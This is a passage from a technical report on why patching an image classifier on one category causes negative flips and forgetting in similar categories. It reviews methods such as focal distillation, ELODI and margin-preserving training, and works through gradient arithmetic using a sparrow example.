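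D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are. In one version it is half the sum of squared differences between their logits, and in another it compares their probabilities. The weight α applies to every training image, and β is extra weight for images the old model got right. The team used α = 1 and β = 5, so agreement counts six times as much on those images as on the rest.

In the first section's example, an update raised the Song Sparrow logit for a photograph of a Savannah Sparrow from 4.6 to 5.1 and changed nothing else. D is ½ × 0.5², or 0.125. Because the old model was right, the penalty is 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. If the old model had been wrong, it would be 0.125. During training, the penalty pushes the Song Sparrow logit back toward 4.6.

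With ResNet-18 trained twice on ImageNet, this lowered the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, with β = 0, lowered the NFR to 3.90%. Dropping the general weight and distilling only the old model's correct answers lowered it only to 5.25%, apparently because the new network has to learn the old one's overall behaviour before it can match it on particular images. Too much emphasis, with β = 20, raised the NFR to 6.94% and the error to 33.55%.

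Giving more weight in the ordinary loss to images that the old model got right works less well than focal distillation. It lowered the NFR only to 5.72% on ImageNet, and it raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist. Focal distillation lowered the iNaturalist NFR to 2.71%, but increased the error rate by 0.7 points.

The method helps far less when the update adds categories. It removed almost two thirds of the flips between two runs of the same recipe, but only 12% when the update added 500 categories, lowering the NFR from 8.05% to 7.07%. This is probably because the old model has no logits for the new categories, so distillation can't compare the two models' logits for them.

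Distillation is also harder to apply when an update covers only one category. In these experiments, the new model trained on pictures of all its categories, so distillation could use images of every similar category. A developer who has only new Song Sparrow photographs can compare the old and new models only on Song Sparrows.

### Averaging several networks

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained networks whose logits the developer averages. Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new ResNet-18 with ensembles of 16. The NFR fell to 1.70% and the error to about 26%, but the developer has to run 16 networks on every picture, with 187 million weights in total instead of 12 million. As the ensembles grew, accuracy soon levelled off, but the NFR continued to fall.

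Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) explained why in *ELODI*. Each training run gives a photograph somewhat different logits, scattered around an average for that network design and dataset. Averaging m networks divides the variance by m, so the logits differ less from one ensemble to the next. The team trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and found that the sizes of these differences matched the prediction well.

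Suppose that, for one photograph of a Savannah Sparrow, the Savannah Sparrow logit exceeds the Song Sparrow logit by 1.0 on average, and that this margin is normally distributed across training runs with a standard deviation of 1.0. A single network then misclassifies the photograph about 16% of the time. Replacing one network with another causes a negative flip, where the old network was right and the new one is wrong, with probability 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13%. Averaging the logits of 16 networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.25. The margin must then fall four standard deviations below its mean to cause a mistake, which happens about three times in 100,000.

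Now suppose the update changes the average lead from 1.0 to −0.2. Averaging more networks makes the old version more reliably right and the new version more reliably wrong, so the flip becomes nearly certain. Zhao and colleagues used the same calculation to predict that flips between ensembles of different designs would level off above zero, and they do. Ensembles can therefore help developers judge a patch, even if they require too much computation to release, because averaging removes the flips caused by chance and leaves those caused by the developer's change.

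By that test, most of the damage from adding categories looks systematic. When the update added categories, ensembles of four models lowered the NFR by about a sixth, from 8.05% to 6.72%, compared with almost a third, from 3.98% to 2.75%, when it added only pictures.

Zhao and colleagues' method, ELODI, trains a single network to reproduce the logits of an ensemble of networks with the same architecture, so the developer needs the ensemble only during training. It compares only the categories with the highest logits, because the team had noticed that when one network misclassifies an image that another gets right, the wrong category usually ranks high in the second network too. For the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ELODI cut the NFR by 29% relative to earlier methods. It works best if the old model was also trained with ELODI, so developers whose current model was trained differently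 benefit less.

### Protecting the old categories' lead

Unlike these methods, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with competition from new categories. It protects the *margin*, which is the correct category's logit minus the highest other logit. The paper argues that margins shrink as categories crowd together, so smaller changes can cause a flip.

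Their method adds a constant k to the logits of all new categories during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose k = 1.5, and for a photograph of a Savannah Sparrow, an old category, the network gives Savannah Sparrow a logit of 5.0 and a newly added species 4.0. The training loss uses 5.5 for the new species, so the photograph counts as a mistake until the Savannah Sparrow logit exceeds the new species' original logit by more than 1.5. That extra margin remains after the constant is removed. New species have the constant added to their logits during training, so their logits can be too low without it.

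To limit that harm, the researchers add focal distillation from two networks, the old model and a reference model that they train in the ordinary way on all categories. They repeated the expansion from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet categories with ResNet-18. The table gives percentages. The paper reports error for the old 500 categories and for all 1,000. Both halves have the same number of test images, so the error on the new 500 is twice the overall error minus the error on the old 500.

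| Training method | NFR | Error, old 500 | Error, new 500 | Error, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.15 | 28.40 | 37.4 | 32.88 |
| Focal distillation (probabilities) | 8.09 | 27.73 | 37.7 | 32.69 |
| ELODI | 7.61 | 27.28 | 37.0 | 32.13 |
| Margin-preserving (probabilities) | 6.09 | 24.68 | 40.8 | 32.76 |

The NFR fell by a third, and error on the old categories was slightly lower than the old model's 25.55%. A version that compares logits reached an NFR of 6.02%, with a higher overall error of 34.12%. The method also had the lowest NFR in two other tests. It cut the rate from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100, and from 7.08% to 3.26% when the researchers retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer.

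The subtraction suggests that the method sacrifices the new categories to a considerable extent, although Ricci and colleagues conclude that it doesn't simply sacrifice them. On ImageNet, error on the new categories is 3.5 points higher than after ordinary training. The same arithmetic gives a difference of about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 points with the vision transformer. Overall error barely changes because gains on the old half offset losses on the new half. When a patch is meant to add one species, the method makes the classifier less likely to name that species. This is the same trade-off as with the constant γ, which protected absent categories by weakening the target.

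ELODI was tested without the specially trained old model it was designed to use, because every method in the table started from the same ordinary one. Its overall error was still the lowest of the four. In the experiment that removes one component at a time, the results for distillation without the constant are identical to those for ordinary focal distillation from the old model alone, so we can't tell how much the second teacher contributes.

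The method needs an extra network trained on every category, and k needs tuning. The researchers used 4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet, but tested a range of values only on CIFAR-100. In their one illustration of competition between similar categories, adding "dog" to a small two-feature network pushed some cats into the dog region. This example doesn't measure the size of the effect, and the main experiments split the categories in half without separating similar categories from the rest.

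### Which pictures does a network keep losing?

If some photographs are fragile in every run, a developer could monitor those. Daga and Ramu provide related evidence, though they measured forgetting within a training run rather than between two releases. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small on CUB-200-2011 and on 2,064 retinal scans, and after every pass through the training data they checked which training images the network classified correctly.

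For each image, the researchers fitted a number meant to describe how fast the network forgot it, then compared how different runs ranked the images. A rank correlation of 1 means two runs order the images identically, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same network on the same training images, but only 0.19 on birds and 0.30 on scans between the two networks. So how easily an image is forgotten depends partly on the image and partly on the network, and a list of images to watch made for one network design would only partly suit another. On the birds, the two networks also trained with different batch sizes, which may account for some of the gap.

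An earlier version of the study reported that forgetting was not reproducible. The researchers had matched images by their position in the training list, but each run had a different list, so they were comparing unrelated photographs. Matching by file name raised the correlations from 0.002–0.137 to 0.35–0.53. Anyone counting flips between two releases can make the same mistake without seeing any sign of it in the output.

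The fitted number is a crude measure because fewer than 1% of images showed the steady decline it assumes. On the birds, ResNet-18 never forgot 55% of the images once it had learned them, and DeiT-Small never forgot 77%. Most of the others alternated between correct and incorrect. Among images that a network forgot at least once, a correctly classified image became wrong on 2% to 5% of passes, and a misclassified one became correct on 47% to 70%. If test images behave similarly, which the study did not check, some of the flips between releases will depend on when training stops.

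Showing the network its fragile images more often did not improve accuracy either, although three runs per method were too few to detect a gain smaller than about four points.

The species that ResNet-18 forgot most were California Gull, Warbling Vireo, Forster's Tern and Blue Grosbeak, all of which have close lookalikes in the dataset. Among those it forgot least were Blue Jay, Pied Kingfisher and the roadrunner, which resemble few other species in the dataset. This pattern is consistent with the idea that resemblance makes a species more likely to be forgotten, but Daga and Ramu did not measure resemblance independently of the network and make no numerical claim about it.

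## Are similar categories hit harder than dissimilar ones?

The species that Daga and Ramu's network forgot most had close look-alikes, but the network trained on all 200 bird species together, so their experiment can't show what a patch for one species does to the others. Tu and colleagues' fungi test retrained on look-alikes, but it had no dissimilar categories for comparison. A simple, direct test would be to fine-tune a bird classifier on Song Sparrow alone, then check whether the species most like a Song Sparrow lost the most accuracy, and whether they lost more than in a retraining without the patch. A brief search found no published experiment that does this, though one may exist. The nearest experiments retrain on larger groups of categories, change how training pictures are cropped, or add many categories at once.

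### Animals and objects

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two experiments on CIFAR-10 with seemingly contradictory results. In the first, a network learned to tell two objects apart, such as a ship and a truck, and then learned a new pair of categories. It forgot less when the new pair was also objects than when it was animals. In the second, the network learned two animals and two objects together before training on a new pair. When the new pair was objects, the network forgot more about the old objects than about the old animals.

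Training a network only on ships and trucks doesn't require it to develop separate features for animals, so a picture of a cat produces much the same features as a picture of a ship. Training on both animals and objects separates the two groups, so later training on objects affects animals less. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a third category, "other", to the initial two-category training, using pictures from the rest of CIFAR-10. This pushed the network to give unfamiliar pictures different features, and it reduced forgetting.

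They also varied similarity gradually by blending each picture from a dissimilar new task with one from the old task, and blending the labels in the same proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends and milder when the blends came almost entirely from either task. But a blend of a frog and a truck is a poor substitute for the natural resemblance between two birds, so the result doesn't show where a pair of sparrow species would fall in that range.

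In their closest approximation to a patch, the researchers trained a network on six broad groups from CIFAR-100, including medium mammals (foxes and porcupines), small mammals (hamsters and mice) and large carnivores (bears and leopards). For a second round of training, they replaced the medium mammals with possums and raccoons and the small mammals with shrews and squirrels. Among the four unchanged groups, large carnivores lost more accuracy than electrical devices, food containers or vehicles. This supports the claim that similar categories are hit harder, but only one of the four unchanged groups was an animal group. The researchers also don't say in the main text whether the second round still included pictures of those four groups.

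### Why very similar tasks can be safe

Ramasesh and colleagues found that the layers nearest the output changed most during the second task, and that restoring their old weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. They therefore analysed a simplified network in which the features stay fixed and only the last layer learns. One training step then changes the logits on an old picture by

change = −step size × Σ (feature overlap with a new picture × error on that new picture)

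The sum runs over the new training pictures. Feature overlap is the two pictures' feature lists multiplied entry by entry and added up. With softmax, the error for a category is its predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others.

Suppose the classifier gives Song Sparrow a probability of only 0.2 on a new Song Sparrow photograph, so the error is −0.8. With a step size of 1, one update on this photograph raises the Song Sparrow logit by 0.72 on a Savannah Sparrow photograph whose overlap with it is 0.9, and by 0.08 on a pelican photograph whose overlap is 0.1. If the classifier had already given Song Sparrow a probability of 0.98, the logit on the Savannah Sparrow photograph would rise by only 0.018.

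So high similarity is safe in this model only when the classifier already gets the new pictures right. A developer patches Song Sparrow because the classifier gets many pictures of it wrong, so the error is large, as is the overlap with other sparrows. On this reasoning, a patch should put look-alikes at the most risk, at least early in training.

Forgetting also peaks at intermediate similarity in even simpler networks. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a "student" network to reproduce the labels that a fixed "teacher" network gave to random inputs, then switched to a second teacher. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The student's error on the first teacher's task rose most when the teachers were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues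 suggest that a student can devote separate units to two unrelated teachers, but has trouble separating two that partly overlap.

They also distinguished the features a task needs from the way it combines them into an answer. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones can use the same features, combined differently. The same is probably true of two sparrow species, since streaks and bill shape help identify both. During training, error peaked highest for tasks that were very similar but not identical. Further training corrected many of those mistakes, so by the end forgetting was worst at more moderate similarity. A patch is often a short round of fine-tuning, so it may stop before any such recovery.

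However, the student had a separate output for each task, so unlike in Mai and colleagues' experiments, its old and new answers never competed.

The peak also depends on how many spare weights the model has. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) studied linear regression on two tasks. They made the second task by randomly rotating the first task's data in a fraction α of its dimensions and keeping the answers the same. With far more weights than the data require, the worst-case average forgetting is α²(1 − α)² on a normalised scale. With barely enough weights to fit the data, it is 2α.

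| Fraction of dimensions rotated (α) | Many spare weights | Barely enough weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With few spare weights, greater similarity always means less forgetting. Goldfarb and colleagues saw the same interaction in a small neural network trained on images with shuffled pixels. Large image classifiers usually have many spare weights, so their forgetting probably follows the pattern with the peak. In both columns, though, a very similar second task means nearly the same data with the same answers. This theory doesn't cover a look-alike species, which has nearly the same features but a different answer.

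### Whether the neighbour's pictures are in the new data

Some results that seem to show similarity protecting old knowledge come from tasks that share data. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) gives a counterexample to an earlier argument that more overlap between tasks raises the risk of forgetting. In the counterexample, the second task contains all of the first. The overlap is maximal, but the model forgets nothing because it is still training on the old data.

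*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) also defines similarity by what the tasks share. Its experiment keeps the first task fixed and varies how many categories the last task shares with it. The network learns the last task after four others, and it forgets less of the first task when the last one lets it practise more of the same categories.

When a classifier is updated on Song Sparrows, adding photographs of Savannah Sparrows to the new data makes the new task similar to the old one in a way that protects against damage. The resemblance between the two species does not give this protection if the new data contains only Song Sparrows.

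### Which categories lose when the average rises

Even training on every category does not always prevent this damage, as experiments with *data augmentation* show. Augmentation adds variety to the training data by including altered copies of the pictures, such as random crops. It usually raises average accuracy.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly severe cropping. At the most severe setting, a crop could keep as little as 8% of a picture. They averaged 20 runs at each setting, which removes most of the chance variation. As overall accuracy rose, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and accuracy on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

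They then tested each of the 1,000 categories for evidence that cropping had failed to improve it. They found it for 4.5% of categories at 95% confidence and 2.6% at 99%. If cropping had made no difference to any category, chance alone would have produced about 5% and 1%, so the result at 99% is more convincing. The problem was much rarer in two newer designs, at 1.0% of categories for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, both at 95% confidence.

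The effect can carry over to a different dataset. Balestriero and colleagues froze features learned on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on 10,000 iNaturalist categories. Adding random crops to the original ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one category from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case among the 10,000, but it shows that a developer can inherit a weakness on one species from training that never had that species as a category.

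In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) looked at which wrong answers replaced the right ones. Switching from milder cropping to the strongest cropping raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected categories from 59.1% to 53.9%. They sorted the most common confusions in the affected categories into four kinds. The last column of the table gives the share of pictures showing the first category for which reviewers also accepted the second label.

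| Kind of pair | Share of confusions | Example | Label overlap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct | 53% | frying pan and wok | 9% |
| Often in the same picture | 21% | seashore and sandbar | 64% |
| Practically the same category | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses | 87% |
| Unrelated | 10% | bath towel and pillow | none |

About nine in ten confusions involved related categories. The count left out animals because earlier studies had found more label errors among closely related animal categories, so it can't be applied directly to birds. It also doesn't measure whether patches do more damage to categories with look-alikes. When the network misclassifies a picture, it picks the wrong category with the highest logit, which is usually a similar one. Fine-grained pairs could therefore make up most of the new mistakes even if categories with look-alikes were no more likely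 to lose accuracy than others. A fairer comparison would need the share of such pairs among the network's ordinary mistakes.

The experiments do show how training on one category can harm another. A severe crop of a car may show only a wheel. A network trained to call that picture a car then labels some pictures from the "wheel" category as cars. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore reduced cropping for the 50 categories with the largest increase in false positives. Accuracy on the 50 damaged categories rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while average accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing cropping from the damaged categories themselves, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried, lowered their accuracy to 43.0%. Changing a damaged category's own training can therefore reduce its accuracy further when the damage comes from training on a similar category.

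### When the label is wrong

Some of these apparent losses come from ImageNet's labels, which give each picture one category even if it shows two objects or fits two categories. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the predictions with reviewed labels, which count as correct any answer that human annotators judged plausible. The average loss on the 50 worst-affected categories shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of categories that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37.

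The earlier paper's most striking example, "barn spider", was among the categories that changed. In Kirichenko and colleagues' runs, its accuracy fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels. Under the reviewed labels, its accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping, so what had looked like serious damage was apparently an improvement.

The same thing could happen in a bird test. Suppose 4 of the 30 test photographs labelled Savannah Sparrow actually show Song Sparrows. The old classifier identifies all four as Savannah Sparrows, and the patched one correctly identifies them as Song Sparrows. Measured accuracy on Savannah Sparrow falls by 13.3 points, as much as for each neighbour in the invented patch at the start of this report, although every changed answer is now correct. Labelling errors in the opposite direction make the patch look better than it is. If some photographs labelled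 Song Sparrow show Savannah Sparrows, a classifier that predicts Song Sparrow too often will have its wrong answers on them scored as correct.

Labelers are most likely to mix up categories that look alike, so label errors tend to exaggerate damage to similar categories more than damage to dissimilar ones. Label errors don't explain all of the measured damage, since 37 ImageNet categories still lost more than 4 points under the reviewed labels. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that the reviewed labels still contain errors, especially for animals.

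### Adding categories in steps

Class-incremental experiments compare similar and dissimilar categories more directly. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2024) taught a network the categories of CIFAR-100 in stages and found that old categories tended to lose more accuracy if similar ones were added later. *Multi-Granularity Regularized Re-Balancing for Class Incremental Learning* (2022) found mixed results on CIFAR-10. The network retained old categories well when the new ones had very different features, but learning a similar category also seemed to help it retain an old one, as with airplane and ship. The paper's method deliberately uses relationships between categories, which may explain this benefit.

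Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, tested the link more widely. Their networks used *rehearsal*, which mixes a small stored sample of old pictures into each round of training. Every old category had the same number of stored pictures, but the networks forgot some categories much more than others. In 12% of the training steps, the network heavily forgot one old category, while its accuracy on another ended slightly higher than when it first learned that category.

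They measured similarity before each step as the average logit the network gave an old category on pictures of the new ones. This predicted moderately well which old categories would be harmed most when the first new group arrived. By the next group, the average rank correlation on TinyImageNet was only 0.25. So initial similarity explains only a small part of the differences in harm between categories over a long series of updates.

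An average over all the new categories may also miss a single look-alike. Suppose an update adds 20 equally common categories, and an old category has an average logit of 8 on one of them and 0 on the rest. Its average over all 20 is 0.4. An old category with a logit of 0.5 on all 20 would count as more similar, even though it has no close match. This problem would not arise in a patch with one target, so the weak correlation is less damaging to the claim than it first appears.

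Tamajo and colleagues found a better predictor of these losses. Categories lost more when their few stored pictures pushed the last layer in a different direction from their full original training set. This mismatch tended to be larger where new categories interfered more with the old category's weights, and controlled experiments were consistent with the interference contributing to the mismatch. A handful of Savannah Sparrow photographs may therefore give less protection than you would expect from the number of species in the retraining set.

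### Choosing a measure of similarity

These studies define "similar" in different ways, and the definition can change which species count as neighbours. One measure is the *confusion rate* from category k to category l, which is the share of k's pictures that the classifier labels l. The rate depends on the direction. If a classifier labels 6 of 30 Savannah Sparrows as Song Sparrows but only 1 of 30 Song Sparrows as a Savannah Sparrow, the rates are 20% and 3%. A patch that makes the classifier answer "Song Sparrow" more often puts the Savannah Sparrow photographs at risk, so the 20% rate is the relevant one. The rate is unreliable on small test sets, since zero confusions in 30 photographs are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

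Measuring similarity by taxonomy doesn't depend on the classifier or the test set. Kirichenko and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree, and scored the similarity of two categories by their most specific shared ancestor. But related categories don't always look alike. Blue jays and crows belong to the same family and are easy to tell apart, while a Warbling Vireo can be mistaken for a Tennessee Warbler, which belongs to a different family.

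Feature distance follows appearance more closely, but each measurement applies only to one network at one point in its training. In Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments, the features of the same animals and objects were close together or far apart depending on what the network had learned before.

Whichever measure developers use, they need to apply it before the update, for the same reason as with chance flips. Even a list made in advance can mislead, because species with close look-alikes tend to have small margins and lose more correct predictions in any retraining. If sparrows lose more than pelicans after a Song Sparrow patch, that may be because sparrows are hard to identify. Gulls and terns are a better comparison than pelicans because they have look-alikes of their own but don't look much like a Song Sparrow.

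## Why does learning one category move its neighbours?

Updating a classifier on one category can damage its recognition of a similar one by shifting the weight vectors in the last layer, changing features that both categories depend on, altering the proportions of categories in the training data, or teaching the network to rely on image backgrounds. These causes often act together, but each should produce a different pattern of errors, so a developer can check for each.

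### Competition for the highest logit

Take three species, where A and B look alike and C looks different. A developer runs one training step on a photograph x of species A and lets only the last layer change. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the right answer:

loss = −log p_A = −z_A + log(exp z_A + exp z_B + exp z_C)

Here z_c is the logit of category c and p_c is its probability. A small increase in z_c changes the loss at a rate of p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 for A and 0 for the others. Since z_c = w_c · f(x), the gradient for the weight vector w_c is that rate multiplied by f(x). Gradient descent moves each weight vector against its gradient, scaled by the learning rate η:

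new w_c = w_c + η (y_c − p_c) f(x)

The step adds some of the photograph's features to A's weight vector and subtracts some from every other. On a different photograph x′, which took no part in training, A's logit therefore rises relative to that of any other species c:

gain of A over c on x′ = η (1 − p_A + p_c) × f(x) · f(x′)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the classifier gives the training photograph probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The training photograph's features have an inner product of 0.9 with those of a photograph of B and 0.1 with those of a photograph of C.

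| Untouched photograph | Change in A's logit | Change in the correct logit | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species B | +0.270 | −0.225 | 0.495 |
| Species C | +0.030 | −0.005 | 0.035 |

If the correct species led A by 0.4 on both photographs before the update, B now trails A by 0.095, so the classifier gets the photograph of B wrong. C still leads A by 0.365.

A's gain is 14 times as large on B's photograph as on C's. Feature overlap accounts for a factor of nine. The rest arises because the classifier gives B a high probability on the training photograph, so the step pushes B's weight vector down five times as far as C's. Ramasesh and colleagues' calculation for fixed features has the same form. The earlier sparrow example included only the rise in the target's logit, not the fall in the neighbour's.

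Training also continues after the classifier labels the target photograph correctly. If all the feature lists have length 1, the first step raises A's probability on its own photograph to 53% and lowers B's to 38%, which is enough for a correct label. But the loss reaches zero only when A's probability is 100%, and a second step would raise A's score relative to B's by another 0.38 on B's photograph. Together, the two steps would make the classifier mislabel as A any similar photograph of B on which B's lead was below 0.88.

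The formula also helps explain why adding one constant to the absent logits may not restore recognition of the neighbours. Mai and colleagues found that absent weight vectors moved in nearly the same direction, but they measured this with cosine similarity, which ignores how far each vector moved. In the formula, every absent weight vector moves against the target's features, and it moves further the more the classifier confuses its category with the target. The logit of the most similar category therefore falls most and would need the largest constant.

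If this competition is the main cause, updating the last layer alone should reproduce most of the damage. The best predictor of forgetting that Tamajo and colleagues found was the mismatch between stored and original pictures, measured in the last layer. Their predictions improved when they added the same mismatch for the other old categories and the push from new categories on each old category's weight vector. These results are correlations. The researchers also measured only the last layer, because measuring gradients across the whole network would have required too much computation, so they could have missed similar interference in earlier layers.

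### When the features move

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features as well. Mai and colleagues worked out the effect in a network with two linear layers, where the first multiplies the input x by a matrix U to produce the features, f(x) = Ux. After one step on N training pictures, the features of an untouched picture x change by

change in f(x) = −(η/N) × Σ (x_i · x) × g_i

The sum runs over the training pictures x_i, and g_i is the direction in which moving picture i's features would raise the loss fastest. Training moves those features the opposite way. It also moves the untouched picture's features, in proportion to that picture's inner product with each training picture. A training picture moves an untouched picture nine times as far when their inner product is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Inside a deep network, the inputs to a layer are often all zero or positive, so the inner products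 can't be negative and training on one picture can't push an untouched picture in the opposite direction.

Whether this movement helps depends on its direction. For cross-entropy, g_i is the sum of (p_c − y_c) w_c over all the categories. In the three-species example, training moves the features of A's photograph along

0.6 w_A − 0.5 w_B − 0.1 w_C

which generally leads towards A's weight vector and away from B's. A similar photograph of B follows, so it can lose ground to A even if the last layer stays fixed.

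The same process can help when an update covers many categories in a new style. The pulls towards particular categories partly cancel, as with Tu and colleagues' averaged copies, while the adjustment to the new style adds up and also benefits categories absent from the update. Mai and colleagues illustrated this with four groups of points in two dimensions. They shifted all four, fine-tuned a small network on two, and found that the other two moved along with their nearest fine-tuned neighbours and stayed distinguishable. The feature improvements Mai and colleagues measured may not carry over to an update on Song Sparrow alone, because there is no other category's pull to cancel its own.

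They also compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer. Their score was the area under the curve that plots accuracy on absent categories against accuracy on fine-tuned ones as the constant γ varies. On the drawings, the original network scored 0.083, training only the last layer raised the score to 0.218, and full fine-tuning raised it to 0.439. On Office-Home, the scores were 0.499, 0.595 and 0.632. So changing the features produced most of the improvement on the drawings but only about a quarter of it on Office-Home. Because the score covers every value of γ, it doesn't measure how much of the uncorrected damage each part of the network caused.

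### Overlap across the whole network

Theorists often use the *neural tangent kernel* to treat the last layer and the features together. Training a very wide network changes each weight so little that the output responds almost linearly to those changes. For each picture x, a list φ(x) with one entry per weight records how much the output would change if that weight rose slightly. The inner product φ(x) · φ(x′) measures how much training on one picture changes the output on the other, as feature overlap did for the last layer.

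Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used this to derive a ceiling on forgetting. For a single update it is

forgetting ≤ σ² × cos²θ × r²

where σ measures how much the old pictures' lists vary along their main direction, θ is the smallest angle between the spaces that the old and new lists span, and r is a rescaled measure of the error left to correct on the new data. All else equal, the ceiling is 81 times as high when cos θ is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. As in Ramasesh and colleagues' calculation, it drops to zero if the old model already fits the new data perfectly.

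An upper bound of this kind can't establish that recognition of similar categories gets worse. Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the output on old pictures, so correcting a mistake counts as forgetting just as much as making a new one. Actual forgetting can also be far below the bound. Their theory treats the kernel as constant, but fine-tuning an ordinary network can change it considerably.

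### Lost features and misread features

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of damage that cannot be told apart by accuracy alone. It treats a feature, such as a bird's streaked breast, as a direction in a layer's output. In the first kind, training rotates or weakens the direction until the network can no longer separate that feature from others. In the second, the direction changes but the feature remains distinct, and later layers still respond to the old direction. Retraining those layers can repair the second kind but cannot fully recover information that an earlier layer has lost.

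They measure how separate a feature is by its *allocated capacity*:

capacity of i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

In this formula, φ_i is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over every feature in the layer, including i. Two features of equal strength at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If training rotates them until their cosine is 0.6, each capacity drops to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74.

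In the simplified model that the team analysed, training does not directly change features that are absent from the new data, but they can still fade under weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Damage is worst when the same features appear in the new data with the opposite meaning. A patch for a look-alike comes close to this, since a streaked breast that used to count towards Savannah Sparrow now counts towards Song Sparrow. The model assumes that the relevant features are known in advance, which they are not in a real classifier. The team also traced features through a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in stages, to show that the approach can work on practical networks.

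A developer with labelled photographs of every species can check for the two problems by retraining only the last layer on all of them. If accuracy on the Savannah Sparrow recovers, the features for it were still usable. If it doesn't, but the same retraining works on the old network, the patch has probably damaged the features.

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning CLIP changes how it represents pictures outside the training set. The paper compared the optimizers Adam and SGD on small training sets. The logits on test pictures of cats and dogs drifted by 25.2 with Adam and 3.19 with SGD, and the ratio was similar for satellite pictures and textures. The features of test pictures shifted along with those of training pictures, which would not happen if Adam had merely memorised the few examples. Adam's drift within the image network was largest in the earliest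 blocks, whereas in Ramasesh and colleagues' smaller networks the layers nearest the output changed most, so the damage may not always be near the output.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that drift in CLIP's features, rather than in its attention (the weights it uses to combine parts of a picture), predicts how much worse it gets at other tasks. These results support feature drift as a cause of forgetting in general, but they don't show whether the features of similar categories drift the most.

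### A different mix of photographs

A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities learns how common each category is as well as what it looks like. If a category's appearance stays the same but its share of the training data changes, its ideal logit shifts by log(new share / old share), apart from a constant common to all categories. For two categories, *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives the contribution of their proportions as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of one of them. This is zero at equal shares and log(0.21/0.79), or −1.3, at 21%, so the rarer category needs that much more evidence from the image to be predicted.

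Suppose a bird classifier was trained on equal numbers of photographs of every species, and is then updated on 300 photographs of Song Sparrows and 30 of each other species. The ideal logit for Song Sparrow rises by log 10, or 2.3, relative to all the others. That is enough to overturn a Savannah Sparrow's lead of 0.4 over Song Sparrow, but not a pelican's lead of 4, so similar species are misclassified most even though the shift is the same for every species.

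If the patch contains no Savannah Sparrows, the ratio has no upper limit. Cross-entropy loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two logits grows, so the damage depends on when training stops and how much the developer restricts it. Even with a less extreme mix, a short round of fine-tuning may stop well before it reaches the ideal shift.

To check whether the change in class proportions caused the damage, a developer can measure how far the Song Sparrow logit has risen relative to the correct logit on photographs of other species. If the rise is similar for other sparrows and for pelicans, the proportions are the likely cause, and a constant correction should work. If the rise is larger for species that share more features with the Song Sparrow, the likely cause is the last layer or the learned features. The developer can also retrain with equal numbers of each species, which removes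 the change in proportions but keeps the new Song Sparrow photographs.

### Wrong labels and new categories

A mislabelled look-alike does more damage per photograph than a correctly labelled target. Suppose a photograph of B is labelled A, and the classifier gives A a probability of 0.10 and B 0.85. With the same learning rate of 0.5 and a feature overlap of 0.95 with a second photograph of B, one step gives A a gain of 0.5 × (1 − 0.10 + 0.85) × 0.95, or 0.83, on that second photograph, compared with 0.495 from the correctly labelled photograph of A. The better the classifier was at recognising B, the more a wrong label damages that recognition.

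Unlike damage from a change in proportions, this damage should be concentrated in the species that people mislabelled. If experts correct the labels and the developer repeats the patch, recognition of the neighbouring species should recover.

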